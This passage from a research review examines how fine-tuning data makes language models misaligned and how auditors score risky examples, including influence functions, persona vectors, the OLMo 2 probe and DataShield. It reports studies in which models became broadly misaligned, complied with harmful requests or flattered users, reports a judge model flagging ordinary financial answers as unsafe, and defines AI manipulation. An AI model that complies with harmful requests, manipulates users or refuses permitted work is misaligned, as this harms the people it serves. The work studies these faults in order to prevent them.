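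In the retraining test, Song and colleagues ran preference training on Qwen3.5-9B with several versions of the data. With the original labels, the trained model favoured the answer marked as better in 68.5% of test pairs. Reversing the labels that Gemini had judged to be backwards and deleting pairs in which both answers were bad raised this to 69.0%. Deleting the flagged pairs without using Gemini's judgments gave 68.8%. On 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had corrected, deletion raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%, a gain of five pairs. The gains are small, and each figure comes from one full training run, although a shorter experiment with five seeds also gave better results with the repaired data.

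After 100 steps, before the losses on faulty and clean pairs had separated, 57% of the pairs with faulty labels had gradients that opposed the direction in which the model later moved, compared with 37% of the clean pairs. The model ended up preferring the answer marked as worse in 59% of the faulty pairs. The rest of the data apparently outweighed the labels on those pairs, so an auditor who expected the model to learn the labelled preferences would have been wrong about most of the faulty pairs.

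### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

Activation methods apply the idea of departure from existing behaviour more directly. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that are each associated with a trait such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers average the model's activations when it displays the trait and subtract the average when it does not. They can then measure how far the activations for any answer lie along that direction.

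To score a training example, they compare the dataset's answer with the answer that the model would have given to the same prompt:

projection difference = *v* · (*a*(dataset's answer) − *a*(model's own answer))

where *v* is the persona vector and *a* the average activations for an answer. Suppose the mildly approving reply about investments measures 5 along the sycophancy vector in both of the models from the worked example. If the cautious model's own answer measures 1, the difference is 4, and training should make it more sycophantic. If the gushing model's answer measures 8, the difference is −3 and training should make it less so.

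The direction has to keep its meaning while the model trains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it can, reporting that vectors taken from early in pretraining can still steer the finished model towards or away from a trait.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines persona vectors with influence functions. An ordinary influence score measures a training example's effect on particular test answers, so it tends to favour examples that share their subject or wording. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test answer's loss with the gradient of the activation along a persona vector. One test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and dining, while Concept Influence linked it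 to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The two kinds of score are mathematically related. The researchers derive the projection difference from Concept Influence by dropping the Hessian, ignoring differences in how the test prompt and the training prompt depend on the weights, and replacing the gradient with the difference between the two answers' activations. Leaving out the model's own answer as well gives an even simpler score, the vector filter. Each step is an approximation, so the researchers needed an experiment to measure how much it reduced accuracy.

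Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half of the examples were sound and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, used influence scores to rank the examples by their contribution to an "evil" persona, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. In every setting this substantially lowered the evil score, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. Retraining on only the highest-ranked examples raised it. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the whole dataset and about 10 after training on only the highest-ranked examples.

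Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The projection methods did well on opinions and medical advice, whose subject matter is close to the questions that test for evil, but were unreliable on maths mistakes. They were much faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the vector filter and 142 for the projection difference.

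In two of the sycophancy tests, the projection difference performed best. Qwen2.5-7B was already somewhat sycophantic before training, and the researchers suggest that comparing each answer with the model's own helped to separate examples that would make it more sycophantic from those that matched its existing behaviour. This fits the relational view, but a second experiment fits it less well. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, its evil score rose from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which ignores the model's own answer, worked best. Training on the 5% of the data that this filter ranked as safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

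Kowal and colleagues also repeated the four-dataset experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which did not become misaligned at all after training on the insecure code. The same text therefore affected two models differently, but the difference was small, since Qwen had reached only about 1 out of 100. The models also differed only in the size of the effect, whereas the worked example involved a reversal.

### Tracing a fault in OLMo 2

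Researchers planted the faults in most of these experiments. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied one that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused requests to do things like spread false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused such requests on their own but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

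Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed in this way. They fed both versions' answers through the earlier model, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences into a vector, which they call a probe. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. A pair scored highly if this difference pointed in the same direction as the probe.

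They then repeated the preference training without the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, and harmful answers on a separate set of prompts fell by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, though performance in mathematics got slightly worse. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing every pair that involved any of the four most suspect models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

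The researchers compared the probe with a gradient method and with GPT-5-mini, which scored how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. Both alternatives also reduced the harmful behaviour, and they did better than the probe when the researchers removed a small number of pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000. Once the probe was built, scoring the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

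This shows that model-specific scores can work in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the harm was invisible in the text. In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or sexually explicit request, or a request to mock a public figure, and the rejected answer refused. Anyone who read those pairs with safety in mind would have questioned the labels. The probe's advantage was finding them among 378,000 others.

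### Access, error and rank

An outside auditor who has only the data cannot compute any of these scores for the target model, unless scores from another model also apply to it. The methods need different amounts of access to the model, and some work only after the model has been trained on the data.

| Method, as the researchers used it | Access needed | Trained model needed first? |
|---|---|---|
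| Gradient similarity (He and colleagues) | Weights | No |
| In-context Shapley (Song and colleagues) | Probabilities for answers | No |
| Projection difference (Kowal and colleagues) | Activations and the model's answers | No |
| Influence functions and Concept Influence (Kowal and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, for test answers |
| Probe (Xiao and Aranguri) | Activations and the model's answers | Yes, to find the fault |

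The methods that need a trained model can help developers explain or repair a fault, but they cannot help them find it before the first training run.

Even a developer with full access to the model can only approximate the influence of its training data. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

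Testing the approximations is difficult too. Researchers usually justify a new score by its agreement with a target such as leave-one-out retraining, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). But the result of leaving out one example varies with the randomness of training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, such as the one in "there are few cars", from a training corpus, and trained small models with and without those sentences. If a score is accurate, the removed sentences should rank as influential for test sentences that only the model trained on the full corpus got right. The high-ranking examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction.

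Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores predict what happens when a developer acts on them. For four open models, they scored fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, meaning a model's willingness to decline questions that nobody can answer. They deleted examples from either end of the ranking, or counted them twice, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of the prediction. The same happened when they scored examples for OLMo2-7B by their influence on refusing harmful requests. The model scored 0.792 on one refusal test after ordinary training, and 0.784 whether they deleted the examples that supposedly weakened refusal or those that supposedly strengthened it.

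The ranking was still useful for finding prompts where a different answer would matter, even though removing the existing answers did not. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts that supposedly strengthened refusal but rewrote the answers as refusals, the score rose to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when they rewrote random examples. One possible reason that removal didn't matter is that many of the remaining examples trained the same behaviour.

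Different methods also give different rankings. Kowal and colleagues found that the activation-based scores generally agreed more with each other than with influence functions, and concluded that the two families measure different things. A developer could exploit this disagreement if outsiders have to trust the scores it computes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

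Even in a perfectly accurate ranking, the top example may have little effect. Suppose 10,000 examples together raise flattery by 10 points, and the most influential one contributes 0.003 points. Removing the top 100 would lower flattery by at most 0.3 points. An auditor who looked only at those 100 might think they had found the cause, when the behaviour actually came from thousands of examples that each contributed almost nothing. Luo and colleagues and Xiao and Aranguri both compared removing high-ranking examples with removing the same number at random. This partly guards against the mistake, because it shows whether the ranking is better than chance, but it doesn't show whether the top examples account for most of the behaviour.

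A ranking also doesn't explain why one set of examples outweighs another. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped OLMo 2's preference pairs by their effect on activations, they found one cluster whose preferred answers complied with harmful requests and another whose preferred answers refused them. The model became more compliant, even though the second cluster trained it to refuse. A list of scores puts the two clusters at opposite ends, but an auditor would have to predict the effect of the whole dataset to know in advance which cluster would outweigh the other.

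## The view that one risk score can serve many models

An outside auditor who cannot get the target model can run the same methods on open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, either recording their activations on a dataset or training them on it and measuring the result. This works only if the stand-ins resemble the target. People who hold this view accept that the harm in a dataset depends on the model trained on it, but they think language models are similar enough that a score from a few of them can serve for the rest.

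If the auditor needs only a ranking, the stand-in models just have to put datasets, or the examples within a dataset, in the same order as the target model would. The evidence that they do this is better for whole datasets than for single examples.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers already use small "proxy" models to choose pretraining data, because training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much. They train a proxy on each dataset and pick the dataset that produces the best one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how small a proxy can be in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets, six of which came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text. They then checked whether the datasets that led to low loss in a proxy also did so in a model with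 760 million parameters.

They usually did, even when the proxy had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less computation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, some small proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's from one dataset to the next. A proxy's probabilities might therefore show which dataset encourages a behaviour, even when the proxy is too weak to show that behaviour in its outputs.

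The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computation, were less reliable. They still tracked the large model on four of the test sets but tracked it poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. An auditor therefore can't assume that a proxy that works for one behaviour will work for another. Ten datasets is also a small sample for estimating a correlation, and none of the tests measured misalignment.

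Khaddaj and colleagues also tried borrowing influence scores, and tested the accuracy of the borrowed scores on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used the scores to predict how a big classifier's losses would change with its training data. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the real losses when the scores came from the big classifier itself, and 0.19 when they came from one a thousand times smaller. The borrowed scores were almost as accurate as the big classifier's own, but both were weak. Weak scores can still be useful for choosing data. When the researchers used scores from smaller language models to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model, it did much better on two language tests than a model trained on randomly selected text. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's computation fell to about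 a quarter of the large model's.

A proxy can also mislead because of how the auditor trains it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a public pretraining dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. At one learning rate the original dataset gave the better model, and at a slightly higher one the stricter version did. The calculation in the previous section doesn't predict this, because it covers only very small training steps. For larger steps, a second term matters:

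change in test loss ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* is the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient, and *b* measures how sharply the test loss curves upwards along the step. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 30 for dataset A, while *a* is 3 and *b* is 4 for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.01, training on A lowers the test loss by 0.0385 and training on B lowers it by 0.0298. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.25 and B by 0.28, so the ranking reverses even though the model and both datasets are the same.

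Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies at a tiny learning rate, where the first term dominates. A GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, trained this way, ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as a billion-parameter model from another family (rank correlation above 0.95), even though the researchers had tuned the larger model separately for each dataset. But they measured only loss and benchmark scores, and a tiny learning rate may not suit an audit for misalignment. In the run that Schreiber and Goldstein describe, DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered the insecure coding task before it became misaligned. A proxy that barely moves from its starting point might never learn the task that well.

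### How DataShield scores an example

In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to individual examples. Like He and colleagues, they study harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training. They score the data with three source models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and use the scores to filter it for models not used in the scoring.

They first find the layers in each source model that most affect refusals. They scale one layer's weights at a time up and down by 10% or 20%, and count how many the model then refuses out of 110 harmless instructions that contain alarming verbs, such as "kill" in a request for ways to "kill time". They keep the three layers that change this count the most.

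Next, Wu and colleagues take 100 harmful requests and pair each one with a refusal and with an answer that complies. They feed both versions to the source model and record the activations of the chosen layers at the last token. They keep the 16 strongest directions for the refusals and the 16 strongest for the compliant answers, whereas a persona vector would reduce the difference between the two kinds of answer to one direction. All the combinations of the refusal directions form a safe subspace, and all the combinations of the compliant directions form an unsafe one.

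To score a training example, they calculate how much of its activation vector, *h*, lies in each subspace:

share = (length of the part of *h* inside the subspace)² / (length of *h*)²

alignment gap = share in the unsafe subspace − share in the safe subspace

Suppose *h* is (2, 1, 2), the unsafe subspace is the first direction, and the safe subspace is the second. The squared length of *h* is 9, of which 4 lies in the unsafe subspace and 1 in the safe one, so the gap is (4 − 1)/9, or about 0.33.

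Activations can't be compared across models, because each model has its own internal directions, but the gap can be, at least roughly, because it always lies between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues average it over the three source models, remove the 20% of examples with the highest averages, and fine-tune the target model on the rest. In a variant, they keep every example but don't train the target on the riskiest 20% of segments within the answers.

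The high-scoring examples would not trouble most readers. In Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, they include a list of signs that a partner is cheating and a list of sayings about wisdom and happiness. The low-scoring examples include an answer that a computer model doesn't dream and another that there is no evidence aliens have visited the earth. The score seems to separate answers that simply comply from answers that decline or correct the question.

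### Results on unseen models

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four unseen models on Dolly and on Alpaca, then gave them harmful requests from two public test sets. The attack success rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o judged explicitly harmful. Across all combinations, it averaged 48.0% after training on the full data, 42.4% after removing a random 20%, and 15.1% after removing the 20% that DataShield picked. The models' ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed.

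The table gives the results for Dolly on HarmBench, one of the two test sets. The fourth column shows the best result from four rival filters that used the target model to compute their scores. One of the four is the gradient method of He and colleagues.

| Target model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Best filter using the target | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-medium | 78.5% | 73.1% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
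| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 34.8% | 23.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma2-27B | 63.2% | 49.8% | 28.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.4% | 29.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% |

DataShield differs from its rivals in both the kind of score and the models that compute it, so its better results don't show that three other models score the data better than the target does. When Wu and colleagues kept the three source models but replaced the subspaces with a single average direction for each kind of answer, the rates for Phi3-medium, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B rose to 35.6%, 28.5% and 21.3%. All three rates are worse than those from the best filter that used the target. The advantage therefore seems to come from the subspaces, and the same score computed on the target might do better still.

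Results from the rival filters also show that access to the target model can help. The best of these filters let through more harm when it used another model to compute its scores. The rate rose from 25.7% to 34.2% for Phi3-medium and from 23.5% to 27.1% for Qwen3-4B. Switching models made almost no difference for Gemma3-12B.

Individual source models disagreed about which examples were risky. Wu and colleagues compared the top 20% of the rankings from four models. For each pair of models, they measured overlap by dividing the number of examples in both lists by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly, and the rank correlations were 0.08 and 0.22. Two models therefore shared roughly 60% to 70% of their top examples, compared with 20% for unrelated rankings, although the researchers call the overlap low. The models agreed fairly well on which examples belonged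 near the top but hardly at all on their order. Some of the disagreement followed the type of task. On Dolly, Mistral picked more examples of extracting information from a passage, and Gemma2 picked more summaries.

Averaging can produce a useful score from judges that agree this little. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a part that all models share and a private part that is unrelated from model to model. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of *r*, the average over *K* models has this correlation with the shared part:

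√( *r* / ( *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K* ) )

With *r* at 0.3, the result is 0.55 for one model, 0.75 for three and 0.79 for four. The experiments show a similar levelling off. On the other test set, adding a fourth source model lowered the average attack success rate only from 13.38% to 13.08%. Wu and colleagues also tried ranking examples by the lowest of the three gaps, so that an example scored highly only if its gap was large for every source model. This worked worst, with a HarmBench rate of 41.2% for Phi3-medium after training on Dolly. Averaging seems to help by cancelling the models' individual errors, while ranking by the lowest gap lets one model's error give a risky example a low score.

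DataShield ranks examples within a dataset and always removes 20% of them, but it doesn't measure whether the dataset as a whole is safe. On MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, attack success on HarmBench was already between 2.9% and 8.1% after random removal, so there was little harm to prevent. In the one comparison available, the average scores also ranked the datasets incorrectly. Alpaca's average was slightly higher than Dolly's (0.032 against 0.029), which would make Alpaca riskier, yet all four target models gave more harmful answers after training on Dolly, on both test sets. One comparison between two datasets of different sizes isn't conclusive, but an auditor would need better evidence than this to compare datasets.

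### Which bad advice does the damage

Most examples in Alpaca and Dolly are harmless, so a filter can help by finding the exceptions. When every example is bad, a filter has to identify the ones that will do the most damage. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI studied this problem in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained models on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education.

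The researchers tested the trained models on 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the career advice. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. OLMo 3 7B gave almost no misaligned answers before training, but about 45% of its answers were misaligned after training on the advice. The researchers then computed an influence score for every example, removed part of the data and trained again. They repeated each removal twelve times with different seeds and data orders, which makes these results more dependable than most in this field.

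| 20% of the career advice removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned, presumably because they had been diluting the others, though a model trained on them alone still became misaligned. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on small parts of the data. The most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60% and the least influential 5% gave 20%, while a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. When the researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence, the rate rose fairly steadily from the lowest group to the highest, so the scores were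 informative throughout the ranking and not just at its ends.

WildGuard, the other guide in the table, is a classifier for harmful prompts and answers. It labelled all of the bad advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. In a separate experiment, they mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard's AUC, the probability that it scores a random bad example above a random good one, was 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores.

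Even on this mixture, removing examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing them by WildGuard's score, although it caught fewer of the bad ones. The difference was small because much of the benefit came from telling bad advice from good. WildGuard did clearly worse only when all of the advice was bad. A content label can therefore identify bad examples nearly perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how much each one will affect the model.

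A careful reader might do better than WildGuard at spotting influential examples. One of the most influential advises someone returning to work to claim that they spent their career break undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but the correlation was moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The researchers concluded that they didn't know what made an example influential.

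### Borrowing influence scores

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about one billion to 14 billion parameters. Every model became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, though by different amounts. Each model was less misaligned when the 20% of examples ranked highest by its own scores were removed than when the lowest 20% were removed.

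The models often disagreed about which examples those were. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model with different seeds gave correlations between 0.75 and 0.85.

The comparison between seeds shows how much of the disagreement could be noise. If two copies of one model agree only at about 0.8, two different models are unlikely to agree better. Dividing by 0.8, a standard correction for noisy measurements, raises the range for the car advice to roughly 0.4 to 0.75, which is respectable agreement. But noise alone can't explain a negative correlation, since it pulls a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. Correlations over a whole dataset may also be a harsh test. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution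 Methods* suggests that scoring methods can agree on which of two examples matters more without agreeing on relevance across all the data, and the same could be true of models.

Paulo and colleagues tested this more directly by filtering OLMo's training data with scores from other models and retraining it. Most of the borrowed scores changed its behavior in the intended direction, but less than OLMo's own scores did. The same was true when they trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family weren't reliably better stand-ins for each other, and the best scores sometimes came from a model of a different size and family. Scores could also transfer better from one model to another than the other way around. An auditor who knows only that the target is a Qwen model therefore can't use that to choose a stand-in reliably.

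Luo and colleagues found closer agreement within a model family. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and compared the top and bottom 1,600 across four models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. For Gemma3-4B, between 12.5% and 15.2% of the bottom examples were among the top examples for each of the other three models. According to the scores, those examples make the other models more willing to decline an unanswerable question and Gemma less willing. This resembles the reversal in the worked example with two weights, but it is a reversal in estimated effects. Deleting or upweighting examples in these experiments didn't reliably change behaviour as the estimates predicted.

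They also used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage abstention. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with the model's own ranking, but it generally beat rewriting random examples. A small model can therefore find prompts for which a new answer will change a larger model's behaviour, which could save developers a lot of computation. But this supports using one model's risk scores for another less than it seems to, because rewriting an answer as an abstention should encourage abstention whether the example came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. The test could therefore succeed even where the original answer would affect the two models differently.

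### The same verdict for different reasons

In the bad-advice experiments, results from different models matched on whether the datasets were harmful but differed on which examples mattered most. This can happen because differences between examples tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. Suppose each of 5,900 examples adds 1 unit of misalignment on average to any model, but the amount typically varies by 1 unit from example to example, and the variation in one model is unrelated to the variation in another. Ranking the examples by their effect on each of two models would then produce unrelated orders. The total for each model would still be about 5,900 units, give or take 77, so the dataset would have almost the same overall effect on both.

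The effects of real examples don't simply add up, since a random 5% of the advice did as much damage as all of it. This redundancy also helps explain the agreement. If almost any few hundred examples are enough to misalign a model, two models can learn most from different examples and still end up in much the same state.

The models' disagreement over individual examples may not matter to an auditor who only has to accept or reject a whole dataset. But their agreement over datasets is limited evidence that stand-ins are useful, because every answer in these datasets was wrong or unsafe, and anyone who read a few could have predicted trouble without a score from any model. Stand-ins would be more valuable for data whose effect is hard to guess, and the models agree less about that data. Insecure code made only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models broadly misaligned on both seeds,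 so an auditor who tested it on one stand-in could easily have approved it for a model that it would harm.

The disagreement matters more to an auditor who wants to repair a dataset, but how much depends on how many good examples the developer can do without. DataShield removed thousands of examples from each dataset, and its source models agreed well enough about the top 20% for that to work. The scores would be a poor basis for telling a supplier that a particular answer is dangerous, because the models ranked the answers within that 20% very differently.

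The kind of harm may also matter. DataShield measures the loss of refusals. Developers train nearly all chat models to refuse some requests, so the models' activations may separate refusing from complying in similar ways. Developers don't train models to become broadly misaligned in response to bad career advice, so there is less reason to expect different models to do so in the same way. The studies also differ in that Paulo and colleagues borrowed scores from one model at a time, whereas DataShield averages scores from three. Averaging influence scores from several models might also cancel some of the errors specific to each model, but it would not help with a target model whose ranking runs in the opposite direction to the others'.

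## Do readers agree on what is toxic, manipulative or sycophantic?

A content label is of little use to an auditor unless other competent readers would give the same one. Readers often agree when the fault is obvious. WildGuard, for example, separated bad advice from good almost perfectly. Toxicity, manipulation and sycophancy are harder to label because each depends partly on things outside the text, such as who is reading, what the speaker wants, or whether a compliment is deserved.

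### Toxicity and its readers

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were, and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs or swearing. In one, the writer asked why there was no white history month. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these five posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and conservatives found them less racist than liberals did (−0.44).

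The political difference was reversed for five harmless posts that contained swearwords. Conservatives found these slightly more offensive than liberals did, so neither group was consistently stricter. An auditor could therefore change which posts count as toxic by hiring different readers. The researchers asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity, which probably increased the disagreement.

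Labels can also change when readers see the surrounding conversation. "Great argument!" is friendly on its own, but probably not in reply to a comment that calls someone stupid. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title.

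| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The groups agreed on 237 comments, or 94.8%. But nearly all of those were comments that both groups found harmless. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, they agreed on only seven. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would happen by chance:

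κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two groups had assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on 89.8% of the comments, so kappa is (0.948 − 0.898) / (1 − 0.898), or about 0.49. The experiment had no second group that also read the comments alone, so some of the 13 changed labels may be due to the change of readers rather than the missing context.

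Automatic classifiers score text more consistently than crowdworkers do, but only until someone retrains them. For years, the usual tool for measuring toxicity was the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text from 0 to 1. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used it to rescore a public collection of about 100,000 text fragments. When other researchers published the collection in 2020, 21,744 fragments scored above 0.5. By February 2023 only 11,676 did, a fall of 46%, although the text was the same. Jigsaw had apparently updated the classifier without telling its users. A dataset that failed an audit for toxic text in 2020 might have passed three years later.

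Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to rerun it after that to check an old result. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 in which researchers used it to filter training data. They object to its definition of a toxic comment as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The same comment can drive one reader away and draw another in, so they argue that the definition wrongly treats a reader's reaction as a property of the text. Many newer safety classifiers use a definition written in a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what the definition is.

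### Language models as judges

Three of these newer classifiers often disagree. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran them on about 308,000 sentences from a public web crawl. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and those two. Part of the reason is that the classifiers detect different things, so two can disagree about a sentence even if each has applied its own rules correctly. Among sentences that four common training-data filters had let through, 69% of Llama Guard's warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of social groups.

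Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and say which they would remove from a dataset. The students would have kept about nine in ten of those that the filters or classifiers had flagged. One filter, for example, had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The nine-in-ten figure probably exaggerates the tools' usual error rate, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on some sentences (kappa = 0.46).

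General-purpose language models also have trouble agreeing when the harm is less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged a chatbot's answers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of judges. On whether an answer was safe, alpha was 0.60 for questions about violence, self-harm or crime, but −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for questions about regulated advice, such as finance, or automated decisions, such as credit scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers in this second group unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The safety verdict on a reply about putting one's savings into high-risk investments might therefore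 depend mainly on which model the auditor asked.

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowdworkers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a similar word at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven models tested had this bias, so a vote among several of them would probably not have removed the error. Haiku did not show the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so the bias may matter more for web text than for fine-tuning data.

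Slurs are hard to judge because members of the group a slur insults sometimes use it among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared language models and moderation tools with the majority view of human annotators on such uses, and found agreement (kappa) between −0.10 and 0.30. The annotators may also have disagreed among themselves. Part of the difficulty is that a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it.

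### What the text leaves out about manipulation

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the savings that an investment fund closes to new customers tonight, and that he will regret missing it. This is a useful reminder if the deadline is real and nobody profits from his decision, but most people would call the same words manipulation if the deadline is false and the chatbot's operator earns a commission.

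Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas: the speaker's incentives, the speaker's intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm it does. The table gives three of the definitions they discuss, with the facts a reader would need but may not find in the text.

| Definition | What counts as manipulation | Facts the text may lack |
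|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making | The speaker's intent, the listener's weaknesses, and whether the listener noticed |
| Baron | Influence by someone who pursues an aim and is reckless about the means | The speaker's aim and how much care the speaker took |
| Kenton and colleagues | Influence that benefits an AI system and harms the person, for instance by bypassing rational thought | What the system's training rewarded and how the person reached the decision |

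Intent is an especially awkward criterion for language models, which can pick up manipulative phrases from web text without planning to influence anyone. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, but concede that it might then include harmless cases, such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user cannot see. By this definition, the most skilful manipulation would be the hardest for an auditor to find, because a chatbot that hides its objective well leaves little sign of it in the conversation.

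People who build datasets of manipulation can avoid this problem by deciding the missing facts themselves. For *IMPACTeen* (2026), Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues had a language model write short scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They told the model what that person wanted and which technique to use. Teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts then labelled the 1,021 scenes.

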